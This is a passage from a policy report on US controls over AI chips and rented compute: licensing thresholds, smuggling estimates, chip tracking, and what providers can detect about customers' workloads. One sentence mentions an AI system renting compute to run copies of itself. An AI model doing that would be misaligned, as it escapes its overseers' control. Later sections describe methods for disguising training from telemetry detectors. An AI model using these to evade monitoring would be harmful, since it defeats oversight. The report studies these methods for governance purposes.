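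In 1912 a manufacturer's duties ended when the drugs reached a licensed buyer. American chip rules now apply for as long as somebody uses the chip, even inside another product. A foreign server maker cannot avoid them by putting a few American chips into a mostly foreign machine.

The licence still applies to the chips, not the rental service, so BIS can restrict remote access without fully abandoning its opinion that renting out computing power is not an export. This approach also appears to leave out data centres in the United States, since a sale between two American companies is neither an export nor a transfer abroad.

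Much depends on what a supplier "knows", which in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided the facts. This partly addresses the worry that gatekeepers would rather not know what their customers are doing. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.

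Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. It says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption adds a control on use to a rule on suppliers. Like the 1912 exemption for medical prescriptions, it depends on someone knowing the customer's purpose, and the same chips that rank videos can train a language model.

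The other main change applies to five countries where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, whoever the data centre's customers are. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, on condition of monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Malaysian company in the example would therefore need its supplier to have a licence for its next chips, while an American competitor in Malaysia would not. Both companies would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to the developer in Shanghai.

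The rule also affects chip factories. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already required chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip if BIS has not approved its designer, unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is in, or has a parent company in, certain countries. The purpose is to stop such companies from designing their own AI chips and having a factory elsewhere make them.

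### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

The threshold is about 760 H100s, which would draw less than a megawatt before cooling. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 times 16, or roughly 15,800. The chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations, but each counts for half as much, which leaves the TPP unchanged.

Training a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations on this many chips would take about a year:

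1. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, 16-bit operations per second.
2. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the cluster performs 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> useful operations per second.
3. At that rate, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take 3.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 386 days.

A developer that could do all the work in 8-bit arithmetic would need about half as long. Newer chips would not help it stay under the limit, because the limit is on the chips' combined performance. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the threshold.

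The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Frontier developers use far more, and a run ten times that size would take over ten years on the largest cluster available without a licence. The licensing threshold is therefore low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training a leading model at one foreign data centre without a licence.

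Splitting the run between data centres would not help much, because the sites would need to exchange data constantly and would then probably count as linked. Developers also train models by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding the good attempts, and this training is easier to spread across sites.

Modifying an existing model takes much less computation. Training uses roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long). Adapting an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which the same 760 chips could do in under half an hour.

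The threshold also allows a lot of inference. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and the chips achieve only 10 per cent of their maximum speed, since inference often uses them less efficiently. They would produce 375,000 tokens per second, enough for about 65 million 500-token answers a day, or to run 7,500 AI agents at once, each producing 50 tokens per second.

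These figures are rough. A company with hundreds of millions of users would need more chips, but someone running a fraud scheme or a hacking campaign would not. BIS describes the rule as preventing access to enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models, but by these figures it does far more to prevent training than running.

The research company SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers could adapt by training their models in China and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of its work.

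TPP also measures capacity regardless of how long a customer uses it. A customer who rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds the limit, while one who rents 750 for three years appears to be under it. The 1912 strength thresholds had a similar flaw because they ignored quantity.

### Objections and pending bills

The BIS rule covers more than the industry had expected. It took effect three days after its release, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS will add up computing power across sites. The definition of linked data centres is very important to providers with many locations, which may have to separate the machines serving customers from listed countries from their other machines.

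Morrison Foerster's sharpest criticism is that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave companies from listed countries remote access. Providers have reason to object, since BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 supported their position.

Others have questioned how the government made the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication that they knew of no earlier case of this. The people who wrote the rule may have had less experience of how export licensing works in practice, though that does not make the rule wrong.

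The early commercial effects look large. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. It also reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that suppliers and investors are holding back from anything connected with China. Some of this may be temporary, as companies wait to see which licences BIS will grant, but it suggests that suppliers take the rule seriously and that some are turning down business that might still be legal.

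Congress is considering several bills that would go further. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes their status in mid-November:

| Subject | What the bill would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Extend export controls to cover remote access itself | Passed the House |
| Chip tracking | Ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips so that they do not reach unauthorised places | Proposed in the Senate |
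| Licences for China | Let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China | Proposed in the Senate |
| Allied controls | Compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers | Proposed in the Senate |

Although BIS now has its own rule, the remote-access bill would settle whether the government can regulate remote access directly, and a later administration could not undo it as easily as the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Chip tracking would partly serve the same purpose as the 1925 export authorisations, which let governments confirm that drugs had arrived. But any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

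In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trains a large model. This is the best-known plan for reporting by cloud companies.

### Which parts of the 1912 Convention have a counterpart?

Most of the Convention's devices for controlling suppliers have a rough equivalent in the American rules:

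| Device in 1912 | Current US counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or declaration for makers and traders | Licences for particular exports and for some new uses of chips abroad | A company needs no licence to make AI chips or sell them at home |
| Licensed or registered factories | Approval of some chip designers, and security conditions for data centres in China that buy chips | There is no general register of AI data centres |
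| Books showing quantities | Export records, and monthly reports on chips sent to American companies in the five diversion-risk countries | Applications to sell to China must also name some of the remote users |
| Exports only to licensed consignees | Checks on buyers, their owners and some of their customers | The exporting government decides who qualifies |
| No exports of raw opium to countries that ban it | A presumption against licences for the most advanced chips to listed countries | The United States imposes the ban, whatever the destination wants |
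| Strength thresholds, such as 0.2 per cent morphine | 4,800 TPP for a chip, and 12,000,000 TPP for remote access | The remote-access threshold adds up many chips |
| Exchange of laws and trade statistics | None in force, though the AI Diffusion Rule had a public dashboard | Companies report only to the US government |

The American rules are generally stricter than the Convention where the two overlap. Duties to check customers and obtain licences are binding, whereas the Convention asked governments only for their "best endeavours" on exports of morphine and cocaine. Officials also learn more about individual buyers than they could have from a morphine maker's books.

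Current American rules have no equivalent of the Convention's domestic controls, which limited who could receive manufactured drugs and for what purposes. An American company can buy 100,000 AI chips without telling BIS what it plans to do with them. American export controls focus mainly on which countries' companies get computing power, and much less on preventing harmful uses of AI in general. The November rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

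The biggest difference is that the Convention was a treaty, while the United States relies on its position in the supply chain. It claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology, including those made in a Taiwanese factory and bought by a Malaysian company. If a country tolerates evasion of these controls, the United States threatens it with import restrictions, tighter controls on chip exports and a lower status in its licensing system.

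This lets the United States act quickly, and no foreign government could delay or weaken the November rule as signatories did with the Convention. But American policy has changed direction three times since the AI Diffusion Rule. The government decided to abandon that rule in May 2025, then issued a looser rule on China in January 2026 and a stricter one on remote access in November. Data centres take years to plan and build, so these reversals are costly even for companies that want to comply.

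A treaty would also oblige other governments to help, whereas they now choose when to cooperate. Singaporean police joined American agents in checking the premises of Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but Singapore's own investigation concerned possible false declarations about exports.

The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, and some American senators want those restrictions tightened. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips. None of these measures covers rented computing power.

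## How many controlled chips reach buyers the rules exclude?

Smugglers had probably brought AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, but the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. This median estimate would be about a third of China's computing power. Prosecutors have obtained a guilty plea in one of the two largest cases, though most of the evidence is still allegations. The controls have made chips more expensive for Chinese buyers but have not kept the newest ones out for long.

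### How do researchers estimate smuggling?

The figure of 660,000 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from the smuggled chips leaving the legal trade and from those reaching buyers in China.

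The first estimate starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips were diverted. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raised the figure to allow for undetected smuggling and arrived at a median of 530,000.

The second estimate starts with the resale market in China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying these and adding an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports gave a median of 700,000.

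Epoch AI then ran simulations that drew random values for each unknown, and averaged the two totals, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases. The combined range is narrower than the range from either method alone, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. That is doubtful, because five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence and both methods rely heavily on newspaper investigations.

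The largest source of uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that journalists and investigators have found a quarter of it, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Its diversion estimate implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The total then depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
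|---|---|
| 80 per cent | About 160,000 |
| 25 per cent | About 520,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1.3 million |

The evidence from the resale market makes the lowest total less likely, but it isn't enough to determine the actual total. Epoch AI based its guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are about 25 and 33 per cent. Epoch thinks these crimes are better guides than drug smuggling. That seems reasonable for large schemes, because catching a regular smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. The comparison is less convincing for people who carry a few chips at a time.

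The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its own estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published others in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Source | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
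| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that smugglers carried more of the newest chips. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI built its resale model on CNAS's. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors announced charges in the Supermicro case.

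CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

### What do trade records suggest?

Chinese customs data show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Drug officials at the League of Nations compared trade records in the same way in the 1920s.

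Smuggling would explain the gap well. A smuggler has reason to hide a shipment's destination from Malaysian officials, but the buyer has little reason to hide the shipment from Chinese officials, because selling these chips is legal in China. However, customs records can disagree for innocent reasons. China might count a server as Malaysian because it was assembled in Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded it as an export to Singapore, its first stop. Some of the servers may not have contained controlled chips.

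At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Adding the two figures together would probably count many of the same chips twice.

### Which cases have prosecutors proved?

Two separate cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Supermicro, an American server maker, says Megaspeed has never been its customer, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

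In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the servers went to a company that lacked the capacity to use so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. But in the indictment they explicitly claim only that $510 million worth arrived there, in April and May 2025.

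One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the $2.5 billion figure or the guilt of the other defendants. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

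Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia's inspections of its sites had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. In Epoch AI's model, anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 could have gone to China.

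A much larger allegation appeared in November 2026. *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that US officials allege a network diverted about 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion to China. The investigation linked the network to a former Megaspeed executive, but Faisal knew of no charges against her. If the allegation is true, this one network moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. That doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is too low, because Epoch AI had already assumed that most smuggling was still undetected.

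Megaspeed's internal records show $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, including deals with a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that the total also includes deposits, loans and linked transactions. Some of the agreements were for computing capacity, and Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad until the November 2026 rule. The records therefore show the size of the business but not how many chips it diverted.

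Officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the investigation. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) announced no charges against the company. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, the New York Times had instead reported that the Commerce Department halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened.

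Megaspeed denies any illicit transfers and says inspections by American and Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, as ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) reports.

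The investigation was still open on 6 December 2026. That day the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia, and that brokers had lied and falsified records to get servers into China. Prosecutors have charged many of these brokers, according to *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia 'because of who they are', not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Blanche also said that the department would charge anyone at Nvidia who it found had committed a crime, according to *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (Ma, 2026).

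Huawei also used front companies to obtain dies, the pieces of silicon that do a finished chip's calculations, from TSMC, which could not legally make them for Huawei. TSMC alerted the US government to a possible violation in October 2024, and in April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. CNAS counts Huawei chips made by TSMC separately from smuggled ones, and Epoch AI's list of cases does not include them, so they would add to the 660,000.

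### Do the controls work despite the leak?

A control that some buyers evade can still be useful if it makes the good expensive or hard to get. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker reportedly arranged an order of servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. An H100 cost about $34,000 at its release. At such prices, a Chinese developer gets half to two-thirds as many chips as an American one with the same budget.

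The legal alternative was expensive too. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. These chips had about as much arithmetic performance as 220,000 H100s, which would have cost roughly $7.5 billion at their release price. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its fast memory makes it good at inference.

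Smuggled chips may also be less useful for training. Nvidia won't service them, and ChinaTalk questions how well they work in large clusters, though Chinese engineers may learn to fix many of the faults themselves. Although 660,000 H100-equivalents was a lot for China, it was only about 3 per cent of the world's total, or roughly what the American developer xAI alone had.

The controls seem to have delayed some buyers by only a few months. Nvidia's Blackwell chips began shipping at the very end of 2024, and prosecutors allege that smugglers were diverting one of them, the B200, by April 2025. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most widely available Nvidia chip on the Chinese grey market that summer.

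Smuggling has also grown, tripling from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimates, partly because the H20 restrictions gave buyers another reason to smuggle. Some price evidence suggests that smuggled chips were not very scarce. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, although weak demand could also explain this.

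A leak of this size still leaves the United States far ahead in total computing power. But if the controls are also meant to keep advanced chips from particular organisations, they are failing. According to records reported by Yang (2026) in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, even blacklisted Chinese universities have obtained Nvidia chips.

The new limits on renting could increase smuggling, because companies that lose access to rented chips abroad will have a stronger reason to buy smuggled ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, more than any of the three medians for smuggling.

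### Could better tracking stop the smuggling?

CNAS mainly recommends checking where chips are, recording who owns them, and spending more on enforcement, none of which would be enough alone.

**Location verification** would let owners prove that their chips are not in China. One method is to time how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the server were in Kuala Lumpur, a reply from a chip in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A chip that responded in 5 milliseconds would have to be within 750 kilometres of the server. CNAS suggests that BIS could make regular proof of location a condition for importing chips.

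This check doesn't rely on the owner's paperwork, which is a major advantage when brokers falsify records. But finding that a chip is missing doesn't recover it. Smugglers could stop answering, and officials would then have to distinguish them from owners whose chips had broken or gone into storage. Older chips might never get the feature. Foreign customers might also distrust a chip that reports to an American company or agency, which would help Huawei sell its own.

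**A chip registry** would record each controlled chip's owner and location. CNAS proposes that exporters and owners notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer a chip. Officials could then compare the chips a company had bought with those in its data centres. Essentially the same comparison exposed the gap at Megaspeed, and a registry would make such checks routine.

A registry is accurate only if people report to it honestly. In the Supermicro case, surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and another person transferring serial-number labels from real equipment to dummy servers. That trick could fool both a registry and an inspector who didn't switch the machines on. The US government would also find it hard to punish a shell company abroad that failed to report a resale and then closed.

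More inspectors would help because BIS has little money for a job of this size. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS's annual budget for export enforcement is $55 million. CNAS supported a White House request to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. It also wants Congress to reward whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. CNAS expects fines to cover the cost of these measures, which seems optimistic if the guilty company is a shell with no assets.

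Inspections show only what is in a building on a particular day. Nvidia staff reportedly had to inspect the installation of the $120 million order for 2,400 chips, but Epoch AI still lists those chips as smuggled. Megaspeed now cites its own inspections as evidence of its innocence.

More money also can't make a government act when it has other priorities. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News. President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid damaging relations with China.

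## What can a compute provider know about its customers' AI work?

A compute provider can usually tell who its customers are and how much computing power they use. Recent tests suggest that it could also tell, most of the time, whether they are training a model. But it cannot tell what a customer is using a finished model for unless it reads the customer's data or relies on what the customer says.

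### Exporter or chemist?

A provider that rents chips to a foreign company does much the same job as an exporter, but it keeps the chips and can cut the customer off at any time. That makes it more like the dispensing chemist of 1912, who saw regular customers when they came back for a refill and could refuse to provide it.

A chemist with a prescription had a doctor's word that the drug was for medical use, as the Convention's rule on pharmacy laws was meant to ensure. A compute provider has no equivalent assurance about its customers' purposes. When a company orders 2,000 chips for three months, the provider knows its name and bank details, but no independent professional has checked what the chips are for. The customer may not be the final user either. A start-up that rents chips to run a chatbot has customers of its own, whom the provider never meets.

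### Two proposals for using providers as intermediaries

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, took the idea of know-your-customer checks from banking. When they wrote, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. The proposed scheme would apply only to customers whose total computing operations exceed a threshold, and a provider can work out that total from the chip-hours it bills for. The provider would have to identify these customers, keep records, look for fraud, and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government.

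They advised against banning Chinese customers outright because they thought a ban would cost American providers business and push China to build its own capacity. They also left inference out of the scheme.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers. They would secure customers' models against theft, record how much compute each customer used, verify that customers were doing what they had declared, and enforce the rules by cutting off violators. For example, if a developer said it was training several small models rather than one large one, the provider would check whether its pattern of compute use matched that claim.

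Providers already do some of this. Heim and colleagues rated keeping records and closing a customer's account as highly feasible. They thought providers' security could stop opportunists but not government-backed hackers. They also concluded that a provider could not block a single model, rather than a whole account, without looking at the customer's code or data.

The US government adopted part of the idea and then let it stall. The 2023 executive order directed providers to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 went well beyond Egan and Heim's scheme by also requiring providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Critics said this would invade privacy and hurt American providers without doing much to stop hackers. President Trump revoked the order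 in January 2025, and ChinaTalk was still calling for the department to implement the rule after the Supermicro charges of March 2026.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judged that governments could immediately use billing records for oversight, and that know-your-customer checks needed some engineering and coordination but no new research. Ansari also found that the United States, the European Union and Britain all lacked an independent way to check how much computing power developers said they used for training.

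The licensing rule of November 2026 introduces some customer checks in a different way. Apart from its exemption for recommender systems, it depends on where customers are based and how much computing power they get, the two things a provider is best able to find out.

### What can a provider see without reading customer data?

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several more. The table shows the main kinds of information they discuss.

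| Information | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details and internet addresses | Who is paying, and from where | Who is behind a front company |
| Number and type of chips, and hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Whether the chips were busy, and with what |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | How hard the chips worked, and which ones worked together | Which model they were working on |
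| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether the machines are serving people outside | Who those people are and what they want |
| Readings from each machine, such as how busy its chips and memory are | Probably whether the job is training or inference | What the model is for |

Providers already collect most of this information to bill customers and keep their machines running, though only some collect the readings in the last row. Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code, training data or prompts.

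Identity is the easiest of these to fake. Banks therefore investigate high-risk customers more thoroughly, sometimes commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. Compute providers could do the same for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model. Egan and Heim also suggest checking that whoever rents the chips is a legitimate legal entity, to prevent an AI system from renting computing power to run copies of itself.

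Billing records are almost impossible for a customer to alter, and they set a firm upper limit on how much computing the customer could have done. If a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, or about 10<sup>25</sup> at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed. The provider therefore knows that the customer did not train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations on those chips. But it cannot tell from the bill whether the customer trained one model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, trained twenty small ones, or answered questions from the public for two months.

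### Can a provider tell training from inference?

Training and inference put different loads on a chip. Inference runs only a forward pass, which processes data from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to correct the model's parameters and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An update then changes the parameters. The update is recognisable from a brief drop in power use, which happens because the chip is mostly waiting for its memory.

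Until recently there was little evidence on how well classifiers can identify customers' AI work. Heim and colleagues cited one that was 95 per cent accurate, but it distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs, not training from inference. They also warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if mistakes meant reporting innocent customers to a regulator. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to fool them.

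Three studies have since done so. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 different jobs on nine types of chip. In each of five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and then improved the detector. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 to record the current for five seconds at a time.

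Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe on one H200, but trained the detector only on the customer's declared work. The detector raised an alarm at anything else.

| Test | General result | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2 per cent accurate | Caught 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest disguises when it had not seen them before |
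| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97 per cent accurate | Caught at least 99 per cent for three disguises and 48 to 88 per cent for a fourth, or at least 98 per cent with an extra test |
| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Caught all 188 hidden sessions, typically within three seconds |

Given these results, a provider could probably catch an ordinary customer who trained a model while claiming to run inference. Disguising training also slows it, by between 28 and 69 per cent for the four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried.

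In both of the first two studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect was training a small add-on to an existing model while mixing in a lot of inference. In Rahman and Tajdari's final round, the evader could examine the detector, and one trick was to train only while a copy of the detector rated the chance of training below 30 per cent. Such tricks evaded the earlier version of the detector up to 94 per cent of the time. But when the training ran across several chips, the detector caught at least 99.6 per cent of it, partly because the chips have to exchange data in distinctive patterns.

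A provider should find it easiest to spot a large training run, and hardest to spot someone adapting an existing model on a chip or two. This suits rules on frontier models, which require large training runs. It helps less against a criminal who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, since that can take very little computing.

False alarms would still be a problem. Rahman and Tajdari's detector misclassified about 3 per cent of other work as training. A provider that checked thousands of jobs would have to take repeated readings or ask the customer for an explanation before reporting anyone.

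Kimpson's method has a different weakness. Someone must first record the declared work, and if a customer slips training into those recordings, the detector can learn to ignore it. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm level completely hid one kind of disguised training, and nothing in the detector's output showed that anything was wrong. Kimpson also used a model with only 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Neither power-cable study has shown that its method works on a cluster of thousands of chips.

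### Why does inference hide its purpose?

Suppose two customers each rent 64 chips and run the same open-weight model, one to summarise insurance claims and the other to write fraudulent emails. Both customers' chips multiply the same parameters by numbers that represent text. Power, memory use and traffic depend on the number and length of requests, and hardly on whether the text is honest. Even a detector that identified inference perfectly would therefore put both customers in the same category.

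The provider can still estimate the size of a customer's operation. Heim and colleagues note that computing power limits how many copies of a model a customer can run and how fast they work, so heavy use could justify a closer look at the customer. But the heaviest users are likely to be popular, legitimate services, and a fraudster may need only a few chips.

The provider could ask customers to declare their purpose, and refuse service if a declaration turned out to be false. This would help investigators after a crime but do little to prevent one, because the provider has no independent way to check the declaration.

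Confidential computing might help with part of the problem. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can confirm which program is running without exposing the data, so a customer could prove that it was running an approved model or had carried out a safety test. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated these methods in everyday commercial use. Even if the methods work, they would identify the model but not what people ask it to do, and the same technology makes it harder for the provider to see what the customer is doing.

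### How much compute do Chinese companies rent abroad?

ChinaTalk's median estimate of about 1.03 million H100-equivalents has a 90 per cent range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The median is more than a third of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies can use in total, and slightly more than the 904,000 it attributes to chips made by Chinese companies. The estimate predates the November 2026 licensing rule, so the current figure may be lower.

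ChinaTalk started with known projects, mostly in South-East Asia. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. A second ChinaTalk article, based on how much computing China's models seem to need, reached almost the same total of 2.8 million. That supports the overall figure but not the estimate for renting.

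ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this compute for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems wrong for a training run inside one data centre, where the chips need fast connections to each other but not to China. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the article and suggested that China's restrictions on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle.

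Know-your-customer reporting would replace much of this guesswork with billing records. This may be the strongest practical argument for such reporting, since it requires no judgement about what customers are doing.

### Can customers avoid the checks?

A customer could split its work among several providers, much as money launderers split a large payment into small ones to avoid bank reports. Suppose a rule covers training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer could do a third of the run with each of three providers, copying the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would see only a third of the operations, but it would also see a cluster fast enough for the whole run, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to track the rate of computing as well as the total. Providers would also need to share information with each other. Because providers are competitors,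 Egan and Heim recommend that the government explain what antitrust law allows them to share.

Inference is much easier to split. Ten copies of a model work just as well at ten providers as at one, because they don't need to communicate. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres would also appear to stay below the threshold in the November rule, if those data centres had no other customers from the listed countries.

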